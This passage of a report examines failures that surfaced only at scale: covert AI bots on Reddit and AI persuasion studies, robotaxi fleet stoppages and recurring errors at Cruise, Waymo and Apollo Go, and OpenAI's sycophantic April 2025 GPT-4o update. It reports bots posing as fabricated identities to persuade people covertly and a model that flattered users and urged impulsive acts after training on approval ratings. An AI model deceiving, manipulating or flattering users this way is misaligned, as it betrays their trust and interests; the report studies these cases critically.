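The moderators published an account of the experiment, *META*, in April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, 2025). According to *META*, one bot had claimed to be a rape victim and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second language model had guessed each person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules, but 13 were still active.

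The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks to participants minimal. Critics were more worried about the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Trust could fall even if the bots changed nobody's mind, and the harm would probably have been smaller if nobody had found out about them.

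Both cases involved real accounts, although in one of them researchers ran the accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Science* in 2026) instead forecasts that groups of AI agents will work together, adapt to the people around them and imitate the way real communities behave. If so, a search for identical links and tightly connected accounts might miss them. The paper, whose 22 authors include Menczer, describes the threat as emerging and its ultimate impact as "not predetermined". The forecast is plausible, but fox8 is weak support for it because its bots followed fairly simple rules and used ChatGPT only to write.

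### How much bots can persuade

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, and in one experiment they raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers did. Their advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A bot that posts short replies would lose much of that advantage.

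The people in those conversations had agreed to take part, while social bots have to influence people who haven't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about 21 points.

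This is the best evidence so far on the size of the harm, and it suggests that covert argument alone changes few minds. But it comes from a test of a private chatbot, which can't make an opinion look popular, get a story into other people's feeds or attack someone in public. Members of r/ChangeMyView had also asked for arguments, so their situation was closer to the open conversation, even though they did not know who was arguing.

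In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of large effects outside experiments, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Fox8 came to light only because its operator was careless, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence for social bots than it would be for something easier to see. Still, people who believe that bots have swung elections need to show it, and they can't do so with the counts from 2016.

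### The four dates

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First recorded sign | 2010, when researchers uncovered the earliest cases, according to Shao and colleagues |
| Public warning | By November 2016, when Bessi and Ferrara published their estimate |
| Cause established | Not established |
| Remedy that worked | None confirmed |

Researchers agree that some bots exist and that unreliable articles spread widely in 2016, but they have not established how much of that spread the bots caused, so nobody can calculate how long the problem took to detect. Without a reliable count of bots, they also can't tell whether deleting accounts helps. When Shao and colleagues removed the likely bots from their record of who had retweeted whom, most of the unreliable articles disappeared too. This result would overstate the benefit of deleting accounts if people would have found the same articles some other way,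 or if many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

Individual networks can be much easier to diagnose. The fox8 websites dated from February 2023, and Yang and Menczer published their analysis that July.

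## Robotaxi fleets that stop all at once

Mass stoppages of robotaxis (driverless taxis) have been much easier to explain than the effects of social bots, because it is clear which cars are automated and their operators can check where each one went and when it stopped. Waymo, a sister company of Google, took three days to explain a mass stoppage of its cars in San Francisco in December 2025. But another company's fleet had first stopped in the same city more than three years earlier, and city officials had been writing warnings ever since.

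### Why cautious cars become an obstruction

When a driverless car's software can't determine how to proceed, the car can stop and send a question to human staff, known as remote assistance. A short stop by one car is usually a sensible precaution. But cars that run the same software tend to have trouble with the same situations, and they also depend on the same servers and staff. A problem with the shared software, servers or staff can cause a correlated failure, in which many cars stop at once.

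Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, and each spends 1% of its time stopped in traffic. If they stop for unrelated reasons, about eight will be stopped at any moment, on different streets, and there will almost never be more than 20. If they all stop for the same reason, the fleet may run without a stop 99% of the time and block 800 places at once for the other 1%, or about 100 minutes a week. Both fleets have the same average, so a regulator who looked only at the average couldn't tell them apart.

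### Cruise loses contact with its cars

In spring 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was seeking permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides at night. The city objected on 19 May in *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC’s Application* (2022). It described an incident at about four in the morning on 5 April, when a fire engine using the opposite lane to pass a garbage truck met a Cruise car. The car stopped beside the truck and did not reverse, so the engine had to wait until the truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. "Minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the stopped state that a driverless car falls back on, and the city argued that stopping did not always minimise the risk. It added that unusual behaviour by the cars would be more likely to kill or seriously injure someone if there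 were many more of them.

The day before the city filed these comments, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. According to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), staff could not see where the cars were, speak to passengers or use the system for steering stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise said the cars could still move over by themselves. That month an employee wrote anonymously to the commission that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity". The commission approved the permit on 2 June.

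On the night of 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a server. Many gathered near one junction, where the city later counted 13 and a witness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) saw about 20. They blocked two of the street's three southbound lanes. The first Cruise employees arrived after about 20 minutes and began to move the cars by hand, but the street was not clear until after midnight, about two hours after the cars had stopped. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told WIRED that many technologists thought a successful demonstration was enough, but that scaling is what makes projects fail.

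In September the City and County of San Francisco (2022) wrote to the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a request from General Motors to deploy a new vehicle without a steering wheel. According to CBS News' *San Francisco slams GM Cruise plan to add 5,000 robotaxis*, the city reported 28 emergency calls about Cruise cars in just over three months, a third of them involving several stopped cars. In one case a dispatcher called Cruise four times in six minutes and nobody answered. Cruise had fewer than 100 cars in San Francisco at the time, and the city warned that a large fleet "could quickly exhaust emergency response resources".

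Cruise and General Motors told the regulator the following March that they had made improvements and had seen no cluster of similar size since June 2022. But in a letter of August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) listed incidents on two consecutive days that May with at least eight cars each. On 11 August, ten more had stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach. Cruise first blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival more than four miles away. It then said that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars, but the city did not think this explained why cars had stopped on more than one street. Whatever the cause in North Beach, repairing the faults of June 2022 had not stopped Cruise's cars from blocking streets in groups. Cruise later lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors eventually closed the service.

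### Waymo in the power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

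The number of stops is an imperfect measure of the harm. Waymo pointed out that it includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion, which the power cut made worse, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The figures also don't show how many stops lasted three minutes and how many an hour, because Waymo treats those details as confidential.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other engines. Another stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to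 avoid the area. One bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At the time, the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual, although most of the extra calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. SFMTA acknowledged that it was hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut itself.

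The two accounts differ about when the trouble started. Waymo detected dark traffic lights from noon and reported no notable problems at them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began returning some cars to their depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. It said requests for help surged at about 5 pm, and it suspended its service at 5:55 pm. But the city's dispatchers had started calling the hotline at around 3 pm. Someone at Waymo who compared those calls with the map of the power cut might have noticed the problem before the evening rush.

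Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. Cars that had already stopped were still there, and the others presumably had to pass more dark traffic lights on their way back.

### How a rule that worked in small outages failed in a large one

Waymo gave its first explanation on 23 December, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and said they had worked in smaller outages.

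A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them:

growth in backlog per hour = requests per hour − (assistants on duty × requests each can handle per hour)

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to say how often their cars requested help. The following example therefore uses invented rates. Each assistant handles one request a minute, so 70 can handle 4,200 an hour. The whole fleet normally sends 3,000 requests an hour, and each car in an area without power sends two more to confirm that it may cross.

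| | No outage | Outage affecting 50 cars | Outage affecting 800 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests per hour | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Confirmation requests per hour | 0 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,100 | 4,600 |
| Requests staff can handle per hour | 4,200 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Backlog after one hour | 0 | 0 | 400 |

In the small outage, nobody would notice the extra requests. In the large one, 400 cars are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes almost six minutes to reach an assistant. The limit is 600 affected cars, and the company would have little warning that it was getting close, because even with 500 cars affected, the average wait in a standard queueing model is only about 10 seconds. So the rule's success in smaller outages was weak evidence that it would work in this one.

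The example leaves out two opposing effects. A car waiting for an answer doesn't reach any more dark junctions, so it sends no new confirmation requests. But it may block the cars behind it, which may then request help too.

Some of Waymo's safeguards would not have helped with this problem. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said a car that lost its connection to remote assistance could drive on and find a place to pull over. In December the connection apparently worked but the answers were slow, so the cars waited where they were. Waymo's four assistance centres can also take over one another's work, which protects the fleet if one centre closes, but not if there are too many requests for all four to handle.

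Waymo bases its staffing on how many requests for help its cars have sent from each city at each time of day. It expects the cars to need less help per mile as they improve, and plans to adjust staffing to match. That makes sense for an ordinary day, but it could leave fewer people to handle a sudden surge in requests. The service might then cope less well with a power cut as the cars improve, unless they also stop sending requests at dark traffic lights.

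In the example, either seven more assistants or a rule that halved the number of confirmation requests would be enough to prevent the backlog. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. By the end of January, it could mark an area as having no power, so that cars there would send requests less often, and it had set up an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, where the service had more than 1,000 cars. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected.

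The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. A few passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, though other vehicles ran into the back of some of the stopped cars. Passengers struggled to reach customer service, and the app still showed their trips as normal, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). A shared fault can therefore both stop the cars and overwhelm the people meant to help.

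Police blamed a "system failure", which means little more than that the cars had something in common. Within two days, outside experts guessed that a communication link had broken, as in Cruise's case. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The suspension limited the size of the next failure by keeping companies from enlarging their fleets, and regulators could impose it without knowing the cause of this one.

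### Whether the warnings were good enough

Waymo told the commission that the power cut had presented "a novel challenge". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, called the conditions unusual "but still foreseeable" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He and Matt Wansley had already argued that emergency plans should allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and for roads blocked by driverless cars. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee had also recommended emergency plans for transport systems.

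Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communication, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have managed an overload of requests badly. Smith had seen the last problem elsewhere in the industry, and noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. Waymo's explanation supports the overload theory, but doesn't make clear whether the assistants only had too many requests or also answered them in a bad order.

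Both descriptions are partly right. People could have foreseen that a large fleet might stop together in a power cut, and that the remote assistants might not keep up. The new part was the particular rule that overloaded them. Outsiders had little chance of predicting it because they didn't know how often the cars requested confirmation. Waymo did know, and it could have multiplied that rate by the number of cars in the city and compared the result with the number of requests its staff could handle.

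San Francisco's warnings had become more specific over time. In January 2023, SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) reported 92 unplanned stops in seven months, 15% of them involving several cars. The city asked the commission to let fleets grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and 400 cars, so that new problems could appear while they were still small. In its August 2023 letter, the city warned about power cuts, dark traffic lights and shortages of remote staff, and described a Cruise car that had blocked a junction for about half an hour that month because a fire had put the traffic light out. Almost everything that went wrong in December 2025 had already happened on a smaller scale or appeared in one of the city's letters.

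Waymo could fairly reply that most of the reported stops had involved Cruise, and that losing contact with a server is a different fault from receiving too many questions. The city had also raised many other concerns, from wheelchair access to where the cars dropped off passengers, and a regulator could not have known which would matter most. Waymo says that its cars have been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If so, limiting the fleet would have led to more injuries by slowing the replacement of human drivers.

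These points weaken the case for a strict limit on fleet size, but not for a drill. Even without knowing which part of the system would fail, the commission could have asked each company to show what its fleet would do if a third of the city lost power. Instead, on 10 August 2023, it approved Cruise's expansion to the whole city at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars, and passed a similar resolution for Waymo. The city sent its most specific letter to the federal regulator a week later, but the earlier letters had already given the commission enough reason to ask for a drill.

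Waymo had a more direct warning six months before the power cut. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted, and the mayor had to contact the company again in December.

Two outside experts called for new rules in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Philip Koopman, a computer engineer, said regulators should now require proof that fleets could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted that regulator to require backup remote staff for major failures. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because it could cut the mobile network and create a surge of requests on the same day.

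### The four dates

The Cruise and Waymo failures had different causes, so each needs its own dates. The dates for the Wuhan failure are incomplete because police and reporters described it while its cause was still under investigation.

| Event | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded sign | 18 May 2022, when Cruise lost contact with its fleet | 20 December 2025, when dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm |
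| Public warning | September 2022, about large fleets exhausting emergency services | August 2023, about power cuts and too few remote staff |
| Cause established | July 2022, when internal messages about the lost server connection became public | 23 December 2025, when Waymo described the backlog |
| Remedy that worked | None confirmed before the service closed | Changes made by 30 January 2026, but not confirmed in a comparable power cut |

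Detection took less than two months for Cruise and three days for Waymo, far less time than for Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Faster diagnosis would have made little difference, since the ambulance delay came just over two hours after the first hotline calls. Waymo needed to anticipate the problem, and the public warning about power cuts came more than two years before it happened. Unlike most warnings about emergent problems, this one identified both the circumstances and the likely weak point.

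At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that it had improved its hotline and its system for prioritising problems. On 4 July its cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again. Dozens got stuck in the crowds leaving a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Having the cars ask fewer questions at dark traffic lights could not have prevented this, but a plan for clearing large numbers of stopped cars would have helped in both cases.

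## Robotaxis among police, road crews and school buses

San Francisco complained for years about robotaxis that stopped in the wrong places. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars also kept driving when they should have stopped. They drove past school buses as children got on and off, into closed freeway lanes and, in one case, towards a gap between police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo found explanations within weeks and sent fixes to every car, but similar incidents continued.

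### How a safe fleet can keep making one mistake

Two independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). But a car seldom meets a closed lane or an officer directing traffic, and mishandling these situations usually doesn't cause a crash. A fleet can therefore repeat such a mistake many times with almost no effect on its overall crash rate.

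Suppose a car wrongly enters a closed lane once in every 5 million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will do this about once a year, too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. At 2 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025, it will happen every two and a half weeks. The software is no worse, but road crews now have a recurring problem. Crashes in Los Angeles followed a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo's cars there tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

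Because the cars share software, the mistakes also tend to come in groups.

Some of these situations depend on local custom. In California, police slow a freeway with a "traffic break", in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by the first one after moving to the state, but slowing down anyway because the officer clearly wanted people to stay behind. Years of driving in a city without traffic breaks would not show whether a robotaxi would also slow down and stay behind the patrol car.

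A car may also have to keep following a signal it can no longer see. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight. The company finished updating its cars in early November.

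### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In the first recorded incidents, in Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo described the incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A company safety committee began reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars dealt with closures.

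On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. By then a passenger, Elliot Slade, had posted a video of his ride, writing that the car had sped up among construction trucks and that police had chased it. Waymo paused freeway rides in four metropolitan areas. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reported Waymo's statement that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure did not separate closed freeway lanes from roadworks on city streets, where cars drive more slowly, so it does not show how rare such failures are on freeways.

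Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs, because a car that swerves between cones to avoid a truck may have detected the cones correctly.

On 8 June Waymo decided on a software recall covering 3,871 cars. In a software recall, a company files a safety defect notice with NHTSA and fixes the defect by updating the vehicles' software. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising freeway construction, give construction more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the cars down if they might already be in a closed area. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. All the cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo had begun returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and passengers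 could take freeway rides again from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

The remedy did not last long. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* summarises a later filing in which Waymo counted eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports the two incidents that led to a ban. On 5 November three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were making a traffic break. Several officers had to block it with their cars, and the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

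On 6 November Waymo limited where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars drove into coned-off construction zones on 9 November. Two days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents.

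On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls filed the day before, one over closed freeway lanes and one over traffic directed by hand. Each covered 4,488 cars. Waymo had already made the second repair but was still working on the first, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The June update therefore did not end the problem, though it may have made the mistake less common. Outsiders can't tell, because Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars encountered before and after the update. It is also unclear whether the cars in November went wrong for the same reasons as those in May.

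Waymo pointed out that none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. That offers limited reassurance, because even if one such incident in ten ended in a collision, 11 in a row would pass without one nearly a third of the time. The DMV based its decision on the people and equipment in the closed lanes, without waiting for a crash.

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result,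 a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move off to let the bus through.

Both features were sensible, and staying out of the way of buses addressed a common complaint about robotaxis. The fault arose from combining them, so engineers who tested only the new prediction method's accuracy could have missed it.

Waymo's monitoring picked up a car driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September, which the company later identified as the first such event. That month, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car doing this. The broadcast led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA had only one report, but it reasoned that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and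 found the fault. They updated the cars between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, after the repair was complete.

According to Waymo, diagnosis took about a month. But Atlanta's schools had counted six incidents since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first incident was in May, software released in August can't have caused it.

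Violations also continued after the repair. The Austin school district in Texas reported 19 violations for the autumn, at least five of them after Waymo told it about the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because the update took 12 days to reach every car. Later violations are stronger evidence. By 5 December the district had counted a 20th, which CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* dates to after the claimed fix, and there were more in January and March 2026.

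The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed one of these incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had initially stopped correctly, so the preliminary account points to a different failure from the one Waymo had repaired.

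In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the 2025 update was adequate, because most of the reported violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records the violation.

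People disagree about whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November 2025 update had made them better, as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The engineer Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record was dramatically worse, perhaps by a factor of ten. Human drivers also break this law often, and five passed the same bus on 12 January. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that the cars encountered, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

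The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. Wilkins reports in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Koopman suggested less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the buses' tracking data to avoid them. Any of these would have protected children while Waymo found out whether its repair worked. The violations in January and March suggest that the district was right to ask for more than a software update.

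### How an update spreads a repair or a fault

Waymo owns its cars and fixed the school bus fault in all 3,067 of them with a software update, within 12 days of starting. When a carmaker recalls a faulty brake, owners have to take their cars to a garage, and some never do. But Waymo had also distributed the fault by software, in a routine release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. A fault can therefore spread through thousands of robotaxis much faster than a bad habit spreads among human drivers.

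Companies can limit this danger by installing new software on a few cars first. This catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a whole fleet would wrongly pass a school bus three times a week, a trial on 5% of the cars would produce about one such event every seven weeks. A company that saw no problem for a month could easily install the faulty software on every car.

An incomplete repair can also increase incidents if it leads the company to drive more. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo reopened its freeway routes after the June recall and added freeway rides in Austin in September. Any remaining weakness was then in every Waymo car on those roads.

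Software updates also make past safety records harder to interpret. Koopman argues that if the school bus fault was new in autumn 2025, the safe miles Waymo's cars had driven before then were evidence about different software. The same argument can help the company, because an old violation may be a poor guide to what its cars do now. Someone therefore has to check the new version whether the earlier record was good or bad.

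Leaving the software unchanged would not solve the problem either, because new roads can expose a weakness that was already there. Waymo traced the school bus fault to a particular release, but it did not trace the freeway fault to one. The freeway fault came to light about five months after passengers started riding on freeways.

### Who noticed first

Waymo appears to have noticed the Phoenix incidents first, since its committee was reviewing them a month before Slade's video. In May the passengers and the police knew at once that something was wrong. In November officers on the road had to stop the car on Interstate 280, and the video of the stop made the problem widely known.

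Whether anyone noticed a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus depended partly on cameras. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while Atlanta relied on people happening to see a violation. Other districts may have had the same problem without knowing it. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident, which would show how many incidents Waymo's own monitoring had missed.

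Waymo called such errors "largely isolated incidents" in June 2026, when CNN reported hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In November it called its latest recalls "standard steps" as it moved into more complex driving environments, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Some faults will appear only on real roads, and the case of the hidden officer may be one of them. That defence is less convincing for lanes closed by cones, which freeway drivers soon encounter. The 13 incidents in April and May, 12 of them on two days, also don't look isolated.

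### The four dates

| Event | Closed freeway lanes | School buses |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded sign | 11 April 2026, in Phoenix | May 2025 by the Atlanta schools' count, 22 September 2025 by Waymo's |
| Public warning | May 2026, when a passenger posted a video | September 2025, when a television station broadcast a video |
| Cause established | In part, by June 2026 | October 2025 for the fault in the August release, but not for every violation |
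| Remedy that worked | None by 20 November 2026, apart from keeping the cars off freeways | Not confirmed, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |

Waymo had an explanation for the freeway incidents about two months after the first one, and for the school bus events about a month after the first one it recognised. But quick detection did not lead to an effective fix in either case, probably because each explanation covered only some of the ways the cars could go wrong. Waymo and the regulators learned that the fixes were incomplete when cars drove into more closed lanes and past more school buses.

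## Chat assistants whose problems appeared only in mass use

Chat assistants talk with people in private, so usually only the user and the company can see what an assistant wrote, whereas bystanders can see a robotaxi drive past a school bus. Only the company can tell whether the assistant is writing the same thing to thousands of other users. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that they noticed within days. Researchers have had much more trouble establishing whether chat assistants also reinforce users' delusions.

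### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such a model by having it write answers to many prompts and scoring them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as engagement weights shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations.

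Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company now believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Waymo's school bus fault similarly arose from a combination of two features that were each sensible.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared prompts, were also generally positive. In an A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new one. Neither test measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had added a test for it to the launch process.

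OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results, and later called this "the wrong call". A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version.

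Users soon complained that the assistant had become too eager to please. The developer Willison (2025) called it "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. OpenAI spent the weekend studying feedback and other early signals, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

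OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for flattery and an early trial for volunteers.

### Why approval ratings reward flattery

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them against their own interest. Researchers had already found in 2023 that training on human feedback can encourage it (cited in Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*).

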